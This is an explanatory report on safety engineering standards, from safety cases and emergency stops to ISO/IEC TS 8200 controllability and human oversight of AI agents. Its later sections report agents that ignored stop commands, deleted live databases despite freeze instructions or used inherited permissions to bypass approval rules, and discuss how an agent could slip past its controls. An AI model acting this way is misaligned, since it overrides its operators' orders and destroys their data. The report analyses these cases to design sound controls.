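Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. A team that has to show a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, which is the aim of a hazard analysis. In the closure example, a team under pressure to launch might test its cars on neat rows of cones and never consider improvised closures.

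UL 4600 addresses this bias partly through its prompts and pitfalls, which make the team answer questions it didn't choose. Koopman calls them a comprehensive list of "Did you think of that?" items. But UL treats the lists as incomplete and expects developers to add to them, so a biased team could still miss a hazard the committee hadn't thought of.

Safety performance indicators are probably the better answer, because they collect evidence against the claims from ordinary driving, where the team doesn't control what the cars encounter. The team still chooses what to measure and where to set the thresholds, so those choices can introduce bias. Ratiu and colleagues add that a large safety case has too many claims to monitor all of them, and that the response to an alarm may come too late to prevent a loss.

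The other main objection is that safety cases turn into paperwork. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod Review, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the work largely as paperwork. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and calling them risk cases.

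UL 4600 is 291 pages long, but developers only have to address the items that matter for their vehicle, according to Koopman in Mobility Engineering Tech. Beuse described a good safety case as a continuing process rather than a stamp of approval. UL 4600 supports this by requiring developers to keep checking the safety case against data from the road. It also highly recommends measuring the company's safety culture, though a company could collect all of this data without acting on it.

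The Nimrod case also shows that independent assessment can fail. The review criticised the safety case's independent adviser, who came from a separate company, for failing to do its job properly. An assessor who works for the developer is less independent than that adviser was, and since nobody has to publish the safety case, outsiders are unlikely to find what the assessor missed.

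## How do machine and robot standards make sure that people can stop a machine or keep clear of it?

Machinery standards are more prescriptive than UL 4600, which lets developers decide how their vehicle will protect people. Most machines need a stop button. If a machine relies on a sensor to detect people, the sensor has to be far enough from the machine that the machine stops before anyone reaches it.

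### The emergency stop

An emergency stop is usually a red, mushroom-shaped button. Under ISO 13850, a single human action must be enough to trigger it. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, but it must not interfere with other protection, such as a mechanism that frees a trapped person. The machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the button, and the reset itself must not start it. If a butcher hits the button on a meat saw and a colleague later pulls it out, the blade must stay still until somebody presses start.

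The designer also has to make sure that nobody needs to weigh the consequences before pressing the emergency stop button. Suppose a grinding machine holds a steel part in place with an electromagnet. If the emergency stop switched off the magnet while the wheel was still turning, the part could fly across the room, and an operator who knew this might hesitate. ISO 13850 forbids an emergency stop that creates new hazards, and notes that magnets and brakes may have to keep working while the machine stops.

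An emergency stop button helps only if someone notices the danger in time and can reach it. Under ISO 13850, manufacturers therefore may not use it as a substitute for guards or other safety functions. The standard doesn't apply to hand-held machines, or to machines where an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk.

### Cutting the power now or later

Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* describes the three stop categories in IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately, so the machine may coast. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until they have brought the machine to a standstill, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brakes the machine under power, but leaves the power on afterwards.

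According to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on the risk assessment. wenglor's *Stop Category* also rules out category 2 for shutting down when there is danger. Category 2 leaves the motor powered, so it could start moving again if its controller made an error.

Suppose the blade of a meat saw coasts for eight seconds without power, but its motor can brake it in one. A category 1 stop, which brakes the blade before cutting the power, is then much safer for the butcher, although it depends on the motor's electronics working properly for that second. A timer can limit this dependence by cutting the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the braking has worked.

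### Why the stop circuit is separate

Engineers usually keep the stop circuit separate from the machine's ordinary controller because the controller may be the part that has failed. Suppose a controller develops a dangerous fault once in 1,000 hours, and the emergency stop fails one time in 1,000 when used. If the two failures are independent, both occur about once in a million hours. If the stop is an instruction in the controller's program, the fault that sets the machine moving may also prevent the program from reading the button. In the worst case, the stop fails whenever the controller does, once in 1,000 hours.

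A separate circuit is also simpler, so engineers can analyse it more thoroughly, and it stays the same when someone updates the main program. The circuit can still contain software. Many machines use a safety controller, a small industrial computer that runs only the safety functions.

### How far away is far enough

ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between a protective device, such as a light curtain, and the hazard. The current edition dates from November 2024, and Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives its main formula:

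S = (K × T) + D + Z

S is the separation distance. K is the speed at which a person approaches, 1.6 metres a second for walking and 2 metres a second for a reaching arm. T is the total time from detection until the machine has stopped or is otherwise safe. D (written D_DS in the standard) is how far part of the body can get past the device before it reacts, and Z allows for things like measurement errors and weakening brakes.

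If a machine takes half a second to detect a person and stop, someone walking towards it covers 0.8 metres in that time. If a person's arm can also reach 0.6 metres past the light beams before they detect it, and the designer adds 0.1 metres for worn brakes, the beams have to be at least 1.5 metres from the hazard. Every extra tenth of a second adds 0.16 metres to that distance, so a designer who measures the stopping time has to use the slowest of ten measurements.

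ISO 13855 doesn't cover running, jumping or falling, and it applies only to people aged 14 and over. Someone running at 4 metres a second would cross the 1.5 metres in under 0.4 seconds, while the machine was still moving. The committee says its speeds have been proven in practice, which is plausible for a factory where people mostly walk.

The 2024 edition adds a calculation for machines that move around. It includes the distance the machine itself travels before it stops:

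S_M = v₀T − (d/2)t² + (a/2)r²

Here v₀ is the machine's starting speed, d its braking rate and t its braking time. The last term allows for any acceleration a during the reaction time r. If the warehouse truck discussed earlier is travelling at 2 m/s and not accelerating, S_M is 2 metres. The standard would therefore require a distance of 4.4 metres, as already calculated for a person walking towards the truck, plus D and Z.

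### Industrial robots

In February 2025, ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer, and Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), is for the integrator, who combines the robot with a gripper, a task program and the objects it will handle. Part 2 avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application can be suitable for working alongside people. For example, a slow, padded arm that is otherwise harmless may be dangerous when it holds a knife.

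IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of ISO's robotics committee, lists some of the safety functions in Part 2 with their default performance levels. The older edition required level d for nearly every safety function.

| Safety function | What it has to do | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stop all hazardous functions | PL c |
| Protective stop | Stop the hazardous functions that a protective device is meant to control | PL d |
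| Enabling function, in some applications | Trigger a protective stop | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Keep the robot at or below 250 mm/s | PL d |

A protective stop happens automatically, for example when someone walks through a light curtain. Its default is stricter than the emergency stop's, probably because workers rely on it routinely, while the emergency stop is a backup. Designers can depart from the default levels if they do a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions calls the annex that lists the default levels informative, but ISO's table of contents marks it as normative, which makes it part of the requirements.

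The speed limit of 250 mm/s gives a technician who has to program the robot from inside its fence some chance of stepping back, because the arm moves at most 12.5 centimetres in half a second.

A robot can also share its space with people during normal work. In hand-guided control, a worker guides the robot's arm by hand. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot adjusts its speed or stops so that people stay at a safe distance, as in ISO 13855. Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people but restricts the force of the contact. The limits are different for clamping a person's hand against a table and pushing a person's arm that is free to move away.

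ISO 10218 has separate limits for force and pressure because the same force can do very different damage depending on the area it acts on. A force of 100 newtons gives a pressure of 10 N/cm² when spread over 10 square centimetres of padding, but 1,000 N/cm² on a sharp edge of 0.1 square centimetres. The standard requires its method for calculating separation distances, but it puts the figures for contact in an informative annex. Part 2 cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, although a newer edition came out three months before Part 2, so integrators still use the 2010 text wherever Part 2 refers to ISO 13855.

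Part 1 now has a class for weak robots that are unlikely to hurt anyone, with less strict requirements for their controls, usually level b. According to IDEC, which makes safety switches, a robot's class depends on its mass, maximum force and maximum speed. The standard includes a test for measuring the force. Since 7 September 2026, manufacturers that follow the European version of ISO 10218 are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive.

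### Robots in other places

ISO 10218 applies only to workplaces where the public is excluded and the operators are working adults. Part 2 also does not cover hazards from the movement of a mobile platform, so if an arm is mounted on a driverless cart, another standard must cover the cart's movement.

| Standard | Robots covered |
|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and the cells they work in |
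| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks |
| ISO 26058-1, a working draft | Industrial mobile robots that stay upright without active control |
| ISO 25785-1, a committee draft | Industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, in the 2014 edition |
| UL 1740 | Industrial robots and robotic equipment |
| UL 3100 | Automated mobile platforms, such as battery-powered carts in warehouses |
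| UL 3300 | Service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, including consumer products |

ISO 13482 covers machines that must touch people to be useful, such as a robot that supports someone while they walk, so their designers can't rely on distance alone to keep people safe. The UL standards give more attention to electric shock, fire and batteries. UL 3300 matters most for the home, where a robot may meet small children. The distances in ISO 13855 don't cover children that young.

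### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

Switching off the motors is a reasonable last resort for most machines, but a two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright. A falling robot that is 1.7 metres tall can hit someone almost 1.7 metres away, or further if it was walking or carrying something. Cutting the power immediately may therefore break the rule in ISO 13850 that a stop must not create additional hazards.

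*Built for the Real World*, by the American company Agility Robotics, describes how the company changed the safety controls on Digit, its humanoid robot that moves containers in warehouses and factories. The third generation at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over if the communication link failed. Agility later put a safety controller on board, which can intervene if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, with this stop the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over.

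A category 1 stop can't help if the battery dies or a knee motor breaks. It also depends on the balancing software, because a standing robot needs continuous control to stay upright. If that software fails, the safety controller must either leave a faulty robot under power or let it fall. A separate, simpler controller that only makes the robot crouch or sit could help, but engineers would have to show that it works from any posture.

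For years, Agility dealt with the remaining risk by keeping its Digit robots behind barriers. This was a commercial problem, because each robot needed a plexiglass enclosure of about 10 by 20 feet. In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. According to Claims Journal, the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people, then stops or sits if necessary to avoid a collision. It also gives visual and audible signals before it moves.

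Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even if nobody was hurt in that time, that record would show with 95% confidence only that the injury rate is below about one in 22,000 hours. By comparison, performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. The earlier models also worked behind barriers, so their hours provide little evidence about how safe Digit 5 is around people.

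### The standard for robots that balance

Agility Robotics proposed a new ISO standard for robots that balance actively, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025). The proposal argued that existing standards left a gap. ISO 3691-4 excludes these robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

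ISO 25785-1 covers industrial robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". ISO intends it to deal with all significant hazards, including those from misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. A second part will cover how to integrate the robots into a workplace. The public abstract of ISO 25785-1 doesn't specify how a robot should stop or how far away people should stay.

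In June 2026 the document was a committee draft under consultation, and the vote of all national bodies was still to come. Novanta, a component maker that belongs to the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule. That would put publication in mid-2028. Novanta also reports that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means, partly to leave room for AI-driven control. This approach makes the text less likely to become obsolete, but a purely outcome-based rule on falling would leave each manufacturer to devise its own test.

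Digit 5 has therefore arrived well before the standard for robots of its kind. Research hasn't filled the gap either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that researchers were slow to adopt the main safety standards.

### When a learned policy commands the robot

A learned policy is a neural network that chooses a robot's movements from what its sensors detect. ISO 10218 has no separate clause on learned policies, but its limits on speed, separation and force apply no matter what controls the robot. A factory can therefore let a network control an arm as long as conventional safety functions can slow or stop the arm. The speed limiter on the warehouse truck works the same way.

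These limits don't prevent every kind of harm, since an arm moving below 250 mm/s can still drop a heavy part on someone's foot. ISO 10218 deals with such hazards through the integrator's risk assessment of the whole application, including the task program. But a policy that uses camera images to choose the robot's movements has no fixed sequence of movements to review. The integrator would have to consider the worst movement the safety functions allow, or restrict what the robot may handle.

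Walking robots make it harder to keep learned components separate from the emergency stop. The whole-body controller of Agility's Digit robot was trained through millions of simulated trials, according to NVIDIA, whose simulation software Agility uses. If the same controller keeps Digit upright during a category 1 stop, a learned component is part of the emergency stop. Engineers then need evidence that the controller can stop the robot safely on a wet floor, with a full load or in the middle of a step.

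Digit 5 also uses AI to detect people, which puts a learned component inside a safety function. ISO 13855 lists protective devices such as light curtains, laser scanners and stereo cameras, and defines their detection capability by whether they can detect a specified test object. This makes sense for a light curtain, because anything large enough to block the beams will trigger it. A neural network might recognise the test object every time and still miss a person kneeling behind a box. If the network takes one second longer to recognise someone walking towards the machine, that person gets 1.6 metres closer, so the slowest detection time matters more than the average.

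NVIDIA says it and Agility plan to check the safety software and AI components of Agility's robot, Digit, against IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 before an outside body certifies them. TR 5469 contains no requirements, so the robot can't pass or fail it. Agility is contributing to TR 5469's successor, TS 22440, and wants developers to measure how often their AI fails and keep monitoring it after deployment. Until ISO and IEC publish TS 22440, Agility and its certifier have no agreed requirements for deciding how often a detector may miss a person.

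## What makes an AI system controllable, and can software agents meet the test?

An emergency stop lets people intervene in a machine only by halting it. ISO/IEC TS 8200 deals with intervention more generally and covers AI systems with no moving parts, such as a program that assesses loan applications. It defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in the system's functioning. The controller is an authorised person or another external agent, which can be software.

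ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), gives two conditions for controllability. The system must be able to show its state well enough for a controller to control it, and it must be able to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A trading program would fail this test if it obeyed every instruction but didn't display its open orders, or if it listed them accurately but offered no way to cancel them.

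According to ISO/IEC, a controllable AI system has two parts, the AI and a separate system through which someone outside can control it. The controls can be purpose-built, like a stop switch, or ordinary functions that are also useful for control. Typing "stop" into an agent's chat window uses an ordinary function, and it works only if the AI responds properly.

Work on the specification began in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The specification's examples include a credit checker and a car changing speed, so the committee probably wasn't thinking of language models that run commands on other people's computers.

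### Safe, unsafe and out of control

A state is a stage of a system's operation, such as waiting, driving or charging. TS 8200 recommends that each state mean something for the system's task and last long enough for people to test it or act on it. Qualified people should be able to observe the state, for example in a log, and defined operations should be able to produce it. Designers can't list every state of a system based on deep learning, because nobody can determine all of a network's possible outputs in advance.

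A state is safe if it neither involves nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any uncertain state. An operator who can't tell what a system is doing therefore has to treat it as unsafe, even if nothing bad has happened yet.

Safety in this sense is separate from working properly. In one of the specification's examples, an AI system wrongly predicts that a borrower won't repay and blocks the loan. This is a failure, but the system hasn't entered an unsafe state. A system can also meet all its own requirements and still be unsafe.

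In an out-of-control state, the system can't receive instructions or can't carry them out. The cause may be a lost connection, a shortage of computing resources or a security problem. Even a parked delivery robot could be out of control if its radio has failed.

### Control points and handovers

A control point is a part of the system's interface where someone can apply a control, such as a switch or a software function. The span of control is the set of control points that a controller needs for a particular purpose. To slow the warehouse truck near a doorway, for example, a controller needs the speed setting but not the route planner.

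A controller engages control by taking over a set of control points and disengages by releasing them. Transfer of control is the change from one controller to another, and it doesn't change what the system is doing. When the night supervisor hands the truck over to the day supervisor, the truck keeps driving. If the night supervisor releases the controls before the day supervisor has confirmed taking them, nobody is in control for a while. TS 8200 therefore allows engagement to include a confirmation.

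Controlling a system also uses time, energy and materials, and affects the surroundings. Stopping the truck takes a couple of metres and may block an aisle. If a system fails to reach the intended state, it may have to return to its original one and try again, which takes more time. Some side effects are permanent, and TS 8200 warns designers to consider this carefully in fields such as manufacturing.

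The specification includes separate requirements for systems that keep learning, controllability levels, and functional and non-functional tests. But the two basic conditions include no time limit. The introduction presents handovers "within reasonable time, space, energy and complexity limits" only as an ideal. A system could meet both conditions and still respond too slowly to prevent an accident, so whoever deploys it has to decide how quickly it must respond.

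### What other standards mean by control

| Document | Meaning of "control" or "controllability" |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | An outside controller can intervene in the AI system |
| ISO 26262, on road vehicles | People can avert the harm once a hazardous event has begun |
| ISO/IEC 25059, on the quality of AI systems | Users can control the system through its interface, as part of usability |
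| ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management | An organisation can influence or restrict activities that create risk |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and functional safety | Either reducing risks or operating equipment |

The meanings of "controllable" in TS 8200 and ISO 26262 are the easiest to confuse, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same vehicle. A driverless shuttle that a remote supervisor can stop within three seconds is controllable under TS 8200. But if a steering fault sends it towards a cyclist one second away, nobody can prevent the collision, and the event gets ISO 26262's worst controllability rating, C3. If the shuttle is instead moving slowly across an empty square with a broken radio, it is out of control under TS 8200, but its ISO 26262 rating would be good because any pedestrian could step aside.

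In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose that makers of driverless cars also measure transferability, or how reliably the car can hand control to a fallback system before a fault causes harm. Makers would record how long the car takes to detect the fault, start the fallback and reach a safe condition. They would also compare the designed fallback with what the car can achieve in a given place, since the hard shoulder where it is designed to stop may be blocked. This would bring ISO 26262 closer to TS 8200, where the new controller may also be a machine.

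### Controllability and human oversight

TS 8200 describes controllability as a "technical prerequisite of human oversight". People can't oversee a system if they can't see or change what it is doing. But a system can be controllable without being overseen, for example if it has an excellent stop function but nobody is in the control room. An operator who is present may still lack the training to recognise a problem or the authority to act on it. TS 8200 also doesn't specify who the controller is, so software could do all of the controlling.

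*Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 42105, 2025) extends TS 8200 to human control and monitoring. The draft reached national bodies in November 2025, and the German public consultation ran until 16 February 2026. ISO and IEC plan to publish it as an International Standard, but its scope is guidance, so it may contain few or no requirements.

The EU's AI Act goes further by making human oversight mandatory for high-risk systems, as VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) explains. It gives duties to both the companies that provide these systems and those that use them. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* is the British version of a draft European standard that is meant to include requirements for oversight as well as guidance.

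### How quickly and how well people take over

Researchers have measured handover times most thoroughly in cars that ask their drivers to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject, one of which analysed 520 takeover cases from earlier studies. The mean takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, but it ranged from 0.69 seconds in one study to 19.79 in another. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and 550 metres in 19.79.

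These times end when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, so they don't show whether the driver then avoided the danger. A sizeable minority of drivers also take much longer than average, and a car designed around the average would leave them too little time. Longer warnings help, but Liang and colleagues found that outcomes get worse when the warning is unnecessarily long, possibly because drivers mistake an early request for a false alarm.

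*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* describes tests of two real cars in which the takeover request came only about half a second before the car left its lane. The drivers had a control point, the steering wheel, but far too little time to use it.

People who oversee software agents often have more time, but they may not notice that anything is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing a coding agent whose work contained silent defects, which produce no error message. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but not in a way that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident in every task, although they found the defects much more often in some tasks than in others. In one of three experiments in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a detailed log of an agent's actions missed small errors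 with large consequences. People spent less time finding errors when they used a redesigned display.

This suggests that a complete log may meet TS 8200's condition on showing the system's state without enabling a person to oversee the system. However, the condition requires that the controller be able to control the system using the information shown, so a strict reader could argue that an unreadable log fails. An operator could find out whether overseers can use the log by planting errors and counting how many they catch.

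Review also takes a lot of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would miss this difference in the work needed to control each system.

People also change how they oversee an agent as they get used to it. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users do this more often, but they also interrupt the agent almost twice as often as new users, according to the newsletter Latent Space, which cites the same Anthropic data. They seem to have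 moved from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. This can work well if they notice problems quickly and the agent's mistakes can be undone.

### An agent that administers servers

Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its web servers. The agent reads error reports, runs commands, installs updates and deletes old files when a disk is nearly full. Its states might be waiting, investigating, asking for approval, making a change, undoing a change, paused and stopped. The company can display most of these without querying the language model, because conventional software can record every command and every change to a server.

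One of the agent's three main control points is the process supervisor, an ordinary program that can start, pause or end other programs.

| Control point | What a controller can do there | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Withdraw the agent's right to change servers | A session that is already open may keep working |
| Tool permissions | Limit the agent to reading, or block certain commands | The agent may run a permitted script that contains a blocked command |
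| Process supervisor | Pause or end the agent's program | Jobs that the agent has started on other machines keep running |

The right span depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants the agent to keep diagnosing a fault without changing anything needs to control only its tool permissions. To shut the agent down completely, the engineer needs all three control points and a list of the jobs it has started or scheduled.

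The agent must not be able to change or disable these controls. An agent with full administrator rights on a machine could switch off a supervisor running there, perhaps just to free memory. The company can avoid this by running the supervisor on another machine, under an account that the agent can't use. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a similar limit on Claude Code's company-wide policy settings, which a user with administrator rights on the device can override.

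### Finding the agent's safe state

Ending the program immediately may leave the servers in a bad state. If the agent has taken four of five web servers out of service to update them, the remaining one may fail under the traffic. If it is halfway through moving a database, some records may be in the old place and some in the new. This is similar to the problem with the humanoid robot that falls over when someone cuts its power.

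For this agent, a reasonable safe state would meet four conditions:

- The agent can no longer change anything.
- No job that it started is still running or scheduled.
- Every change is either complete or fully undone.
- Enough servers are working to handle the traffic.

A controlled stop would first block new changes, then finish or undo the current one, and only then withdraw the agent's credentials and end the program. Databases group related operations into transactions, which take effect either completely or not at all, so conventional software can undo an unfinished one. Many other server changes have no such mechanism. If the company relies on the agent to finish or undo them, the agent becomes part of its own safety function, and the company needs evidence that it does this reliably.

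When an engineer takes over from the agent, the engineer should get a list of completed changes, unfinished changes and scheduled jobs. The list should come from the servers' records, because the agent's summary may be wrong. The engineer then confirms the takeover, and the agent loses its write access before the engineer types the first command. Otherwise, the agent could, for example, delete a file again after the engineer restores it. When the engineer hands control back, the agent has to read the current state of the servers instead of continuing with its old plan.

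### Twenty actions in forty seconds

Suppose the agent performs 30 actions a minute, and an engineer needs 40 seconds to notice a problem and stop it. By then, the agent has performed another

30 × 40/60 = 20 actions.

If all 20 actions are reversible, the engineer can undo them, although it may take a while. But if 5% of the agent's actions are irreversible and occur at random, the chance that at least one of the 20 is irreversible is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Even a good stop function can't undo an irreversible action, so the agent needs approval before it takes one.

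Real agents can do damage even faster. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 reported incidents. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. An engineer who needs 40 seconds would be more than half a minute too late. The incidents come from two public databases, so they can't establish how often such damage happens.

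Companies can also limit how many steps an agent takes before it has to wait for a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. At 30 actions a minute, ten steps take 20 seconds. The cap limits the number of mistakes even if nobody is watching, but a single step could still do serious damage, such as deleting a database.

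TS 8200 permits a faster controller, such as a monitoring program that reacts within a second. The agent would then complete at most one more action. Such a program works for rules that are easy to write, such as a ban on deleting backups. A monitor that has to judge whether a complicated configuration change is harmful may need a language model, and the company would then have to show that the monitor is reliable too.

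Requiring approval for irreversible actions can also overload the engineer with requests. If these actions make up 5% of the agent's work, a request arrives every 40 seconds, or 90 an hour, and few people would examine each one properly. The company should make as many actions reversible as it can, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days and copying each database before a change. If this leaves only 1 irreversible action in 1,000, the engineer gets about two requests an hour and has time to check whether a recent backup exists and works.

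Some actions will always need approval. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* explains that no control on the user's own computer can take back a message the agent has sent or a file it has published. Claude Code therefore requires approval before such actions instead of just monitoring them.

The approval rule also needs technical enforcement. According to Wang and colleagues, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to freeze all changes. Amazon's agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In the server example, the agent shouldn't hold the credential for deleting databases. A separate program could use it once, for the specific deletion the engineer approved.

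### How much depends on the model

A server agent can meet the two conditions in TS 8200 if the company builds good controls around it. The conditions apply to the whole system, so the same language model may be controllable in one company and not in another. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude from their incidents that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how a company deploys the agent as well as on the model.

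The condition that a system show its state is harder to meet for an agent's plans than for its actions. A log can show that the agent deleted a folder, but the engineer may also want to know why and what it will do next. Recent models show less of their reasoning than earlier ones, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). An engineer can shut the agent down without knowing its reasons, but knowing them helps in deciding whether to do so and in redirecting the agent without stopping it completely.

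In tests, models also have not always complied with instructions to stop. Wang and colleagues report a similar case in ordinary use, in which an agent built on the software OpenClaw kept deleting the contents of an email inbox after its user had repeatedly told it to stop. Whatever the reason, the stop commands did not work as a control. Ending the program or revoking its access to the mailbox would not have depended on the model's cooperation.

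Microsoft is trying to make its models themselves more cooperative. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that requires its models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

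A model that followed this code would be easier to control in situations engineers hadn't foreseen. For example, it wouldn't schedule a job to restart itself after a shutdown, even if nobody had thought to block that. But the code describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave, so a company that uses one still needs evidence that its own agent stops when told to.

The company could get some of this evidence by running realistic tasks on copies of its servers, ordering a stop at random moments, and checking whether the whole system reaches the safe state within a set time. If the system passes all 300 of 300 independent trials, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 1%. It would have to repeat the trials after changing the model, tools or permissions.

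## What do the standards mean by trust, and what do the certificates attest?

A company can test whether its own agent stops when told to, but a customer who buys an AI product usually can't, and has to decide how far to trust the seller. A certificate can help the customer decide if they know what the assessor examined.

### Trust and trustworthiness

ISO/IEC's Technical Report *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (TR 24028, 2020) defines trust as the degree to which a user or other stakeholder has confidence that a system will behave as intended. It defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Both definitions appear in *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working list of the terms used by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI.

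Trust is therefore an attitude, and trustworthiness is a property of the system. The two can change independently. If a company gives its chatbot a warmer tone, customers may trust it more even though its answers are no more accurate. An owner may stop trusting a reliable gas detector after one false alarm.

The standards on AI quality make the same distinction. ISO/IEC TS 25058, a guide to evaluating AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2024), lists trust under user satisfaction, alongside usefulness, pleasure and comfort, and lists robustness under reliability. An evaluator could measure trust with a questionnaire, but would have to test the system to measure robustness.

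The definition of trustworthiness is very general. ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee on information technology, reached it by collecting contributions and distilling what they had in common. Trustworthiness under this definition depends on what people expect. A translation app may be trustworthy for restaurant menus but not for hospital consent forms, so its maker can make it more trustworthy by improving the translations or by telling people not to use it in hospitals. Both are legitimate, but a maker could also lower expectations until almost any product met them.

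TR 24028 leaves levels of trustworthiness out of its scope, so "trustworthy AI" has no equivalent of SIL 2. The report's definition gives twelve example characteristics, including safety, privacy, accountability and usability. The ones that matter depend on the product, and they can conflict. For example, a detailed log of every conversation makes a chatbot's operator more accountable but reduces its users' privacy.

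ISO/IEC 25059 divides the idea into narrower terms. One is intervenability, which ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2022), a draft of the first edition, defines as the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm. This adds a requirement to act in time that the two basic conditions in TS 8200 lack, although the definition sets no maximum time. The draft also warns that machine-learning methods don't usually give correct results in all circumstances, so evaluators have to measure the methods' errors carefully.

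The draft second edition, CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), treats trustworthiness both as a continuing process within an organisation, guided by ISO/IEC 42001, and as a set of system properties. National bodies finished voting on the draft in March 2026.

### Why trust should match performance

Suppose an AI system proposes cooling plans for a data centre. Checking a plan takes an operator five minutes, and a bad plan that nobody catches causes ten hours of repair work. For simplicity, assume the check catches every bad plan.

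If 2% of the plans are bad, approving them unchecked loses an average of 0.02 × 600 = 12 minutes per plan, so the operator should check each one. If only 0.5% are bad, the average loss is 3 minutes and checking isn't worthwhile. The break-even point is 5/600, or about 0.8%.

An operator who believes the error rate is 0.5% when it is really 2% will skip the checks and lose 7 minutes per plan compared with checking. An operator who makes the opposite mistake wastes 2 minutes per plan. Too little trust can also be dangerous, for example when a driver takes over from an automated car because it has slowed for black ice. If a bad plan could injure someone, the operator should keep checking even when the error rate is much lower.

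A certificate is useful to this operator if it brings their estimate of the error rate closer to the true rate. If it only makes them feel safer, they may stop checking too soon.

### When a self-driving car has earned enough trust

A new product has no record from which to estimate its error rate. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes the circular problem this creates for self-driving cars, in which a developer can't be confident that its cars are safe enough until many of them have driven on public roads, but can't justify putting them there without that confidence.

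Koopman and Wagner propose requiring less confidence at launch while keeping the required level of safety the same. The developer's best estimate must be that the cars are acceptably safe, but the range of uncertainty around that estimate may include unacceptable outcomes. In exchange, the developer commits to reducing that uncertainty quickly once the cars are in service.

In their RAND study of early deployment, Kalra and Groves assumed that everyone knew how safe the cars were when they went into service. Koopman and Wagner consider a developer that may be wrong about how safe its cars are.

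Their approach has four parts. The first is as much analysis, simulation and testing as is reasonably practicable. In their example, a developer simulates 10 billion miles based on 100 million miles of recorded driving, and drives 10 million miles to check the simulations.

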